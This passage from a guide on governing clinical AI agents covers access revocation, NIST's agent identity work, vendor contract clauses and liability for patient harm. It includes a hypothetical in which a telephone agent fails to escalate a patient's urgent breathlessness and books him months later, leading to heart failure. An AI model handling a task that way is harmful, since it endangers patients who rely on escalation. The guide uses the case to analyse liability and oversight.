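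Suppose the hospital suspends a doctor at seven on Monday evening, when the agent has finished 11 of her 18 chart summaries for Tuesday. The agent should stop reading at once. The Coalition for Secure AI allows a short grace period for work in progress but favours fast revocation where the risk is high. Chart reading doesn't need a grace period, because an unfinished summary harms nobody if the agent discards it. The doctor who takes over can delegate permission to the agent and have it start again.

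The agent's own credentials still work, so its office tasks need different treatment:

- Mr. Pruitt's booked scan stays on the schedule, but another cardiologist should confirm the order and agree to receive the result. Cancelling it automatically could delay care that he still needs.
- A pending authorization request can continue if the new cardiologist confirms the order. The insurer's questions must go to that doctor, because a message to Dr. Haddad's old inbox might go unanswered until the request fails.
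- A claim for a visit she completed before leaving can still go out under her NPI. If the hospital suspended her over the quality of her notes or her billing, a person should review her unsent claims first.
- A draft note that she never signed remains a draft. The agent must not sign it for her or present it as another doctor's work.

When a clinician goes on holiday, the hospital can pause her delegation and let a colleague grant a new one for the patients the colleague is covering. If the agent keeps using her token while she is away, the log will record her as the person reading the charts.

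Removing an agent permanently takes more work than suspending it. The hospital cancels its tokens and client ID, destroys its private keys, closes its outside accounts, deletes or returns patient data, and marks the registry entry as retired, but it should keep the logs.

### NIST's agent identity project

Hospitals would benefit from a tested example of these controls, and NIST plans to build one for organisations in general. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, among other questions. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 responses.

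NIST has since published advice but no tested design for agents. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026). In October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

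NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project will eventually produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI.) In November the project was still at the planning stage, and its page described a draft project description as a future step. A hospital deploying an agent this winter will have to do so before the guide is finished.

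### What the vendor's contract should say

The hospital's power to stop an agent depends partly on its contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clauses are a good starting point, although a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get them all.

The sample requires the vendor to report critical incidents within two hours and others within 24 hours. Incidents include model failures and unusual performance as well as security breaches. The sample does not specify when the two hours begin, so the hospital should add that they run from the vendor's discovery of the problem. The hospital should also define "critical" to include mass cancellations and batches of wrong claims, which a vendor might otherwise classify as ordinary bugs.

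The sample agreement for business associates suggests notice within two days for incidents that expose patient data. HIPAA itself allows a business associate up to 60 days but prohibits unreasonable delay.

The sample requires 30 days' notice of updates, with details of any change to the model. The hospital tests the update first and may delay or reject it. That right is less useful if the vendor's supplier is about to retire the old model, so the contract should also require early warning of retirements.

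The clauses on logs require the vendor to provide logs after an incident and allow audits on 30 days' notice. But a vendor that deletes transcripts after three weeks could comply and have nothing left to show. The hospital should require the vendor to preserve the relevant logs as soon as either side reports a problem. The termination section also requires the vendor to destroy the hospital's data, including logs, so the hospital must copy them first.

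That section covers data but not access tokens. The hospital should add a duty to delete all stored tokens and keys, but should still revoke them itself.

The sample liability clause has a larger gap. The guide warns against a cap that unfairly limits compensation for harm to patients, but the clause lifts the cap only for breaches of confidentiality or data security, intellectual property claims, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and privacy violations. If an ordinary careless error led the agent to give a patient the wrong instructions, compensation would still be capped. A hospital that copies the clause should add injury to patients as an exception.

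### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Suppose Mr. Pruitt tells the telephone agent that he wakes up breathless, and the agent books him for June instead of transferring him to a nurse. He is admitted to hospital in March with heart failure that earlier treatment might have prevented. The billing rules under the False Claims Act don't help him. He would probably sue for negligence, and would have to show that somebody owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the harm.

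Dr. Haddad has a good defence if she did not know about the call. The agent was using its own credentials, and she had not asked it to assess symptoms. Her defence is weaker if the agent messaged her about the breathlessness and she ignored it.

She also faces more legal risk when she relies on a chart summary. If the summary leaves out a dangerous potassium result that she could have seen in the EHR, the patient can argue that a careful cardiologist would have looked. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what competent doctors normally do, which may change as summaries become common. Courts have not settled how much checking the standard of care requires when an agent reads the chart.

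The provider organisation is the most likely defendant for the missed call. An employer normally answers for its employees' negligence at work, and a hospital can also be liable for its own failures, as the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Mr. Pruitt could argue that the hospital tested the agent badly, gave it no rule for urgent symptoms or ignored earlier complaints.

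It is less clear whether the hospital would be liable for the agent's mistake if its staff had acted reasonably. If a human clerk had made the same mistake, the hospital could be liable even if it had trained the clerk well. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. On that view, the patient has to show that a person or an organisation was at fault. A court could instead decide that a hospital that replaces a clerk with software should bear the same risk as before. That seems fairer to the patient, who didn't choose whether a person or software would answer the phone, but American courts have not settled the question for clinical AI agents.

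In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that software is responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The case concerned a small sum and does not bind American courts, but a hospital would find its reasoning hard to rebut.

The vendor may be liable if it designed the agent carelessly or failed to warn of a known weakness. Mr. Pruitt could also claim that the agent was a defective product, and in many states that can mean he doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but that was an early ruling about a consumer app. The vendor would argue that the hospital had changed the agent's instructions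 or skipped a required review.

Several parties can share the blame. If an update removed the rule for urgent calls and the hospital never tested the new version, a jury could fault both the vendor and the hospital. State law determines how they divide the damages, and in some states the patient can collect the full amount from either one.

The contract can shift the cost between the hospital and the vendor, but it can't take away Mr. Pruitt's claim, because he never signed it. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause, the vendor covers claims arising from the agent's output only if the hospital used the agent properly. A hospital whose clerks approved forms without reading them might lose that protection. A start-up vendor may also be unable to pay the claims it agreed to cover, so the hospital should ask for proof of insurance before the agent starts taking calls.
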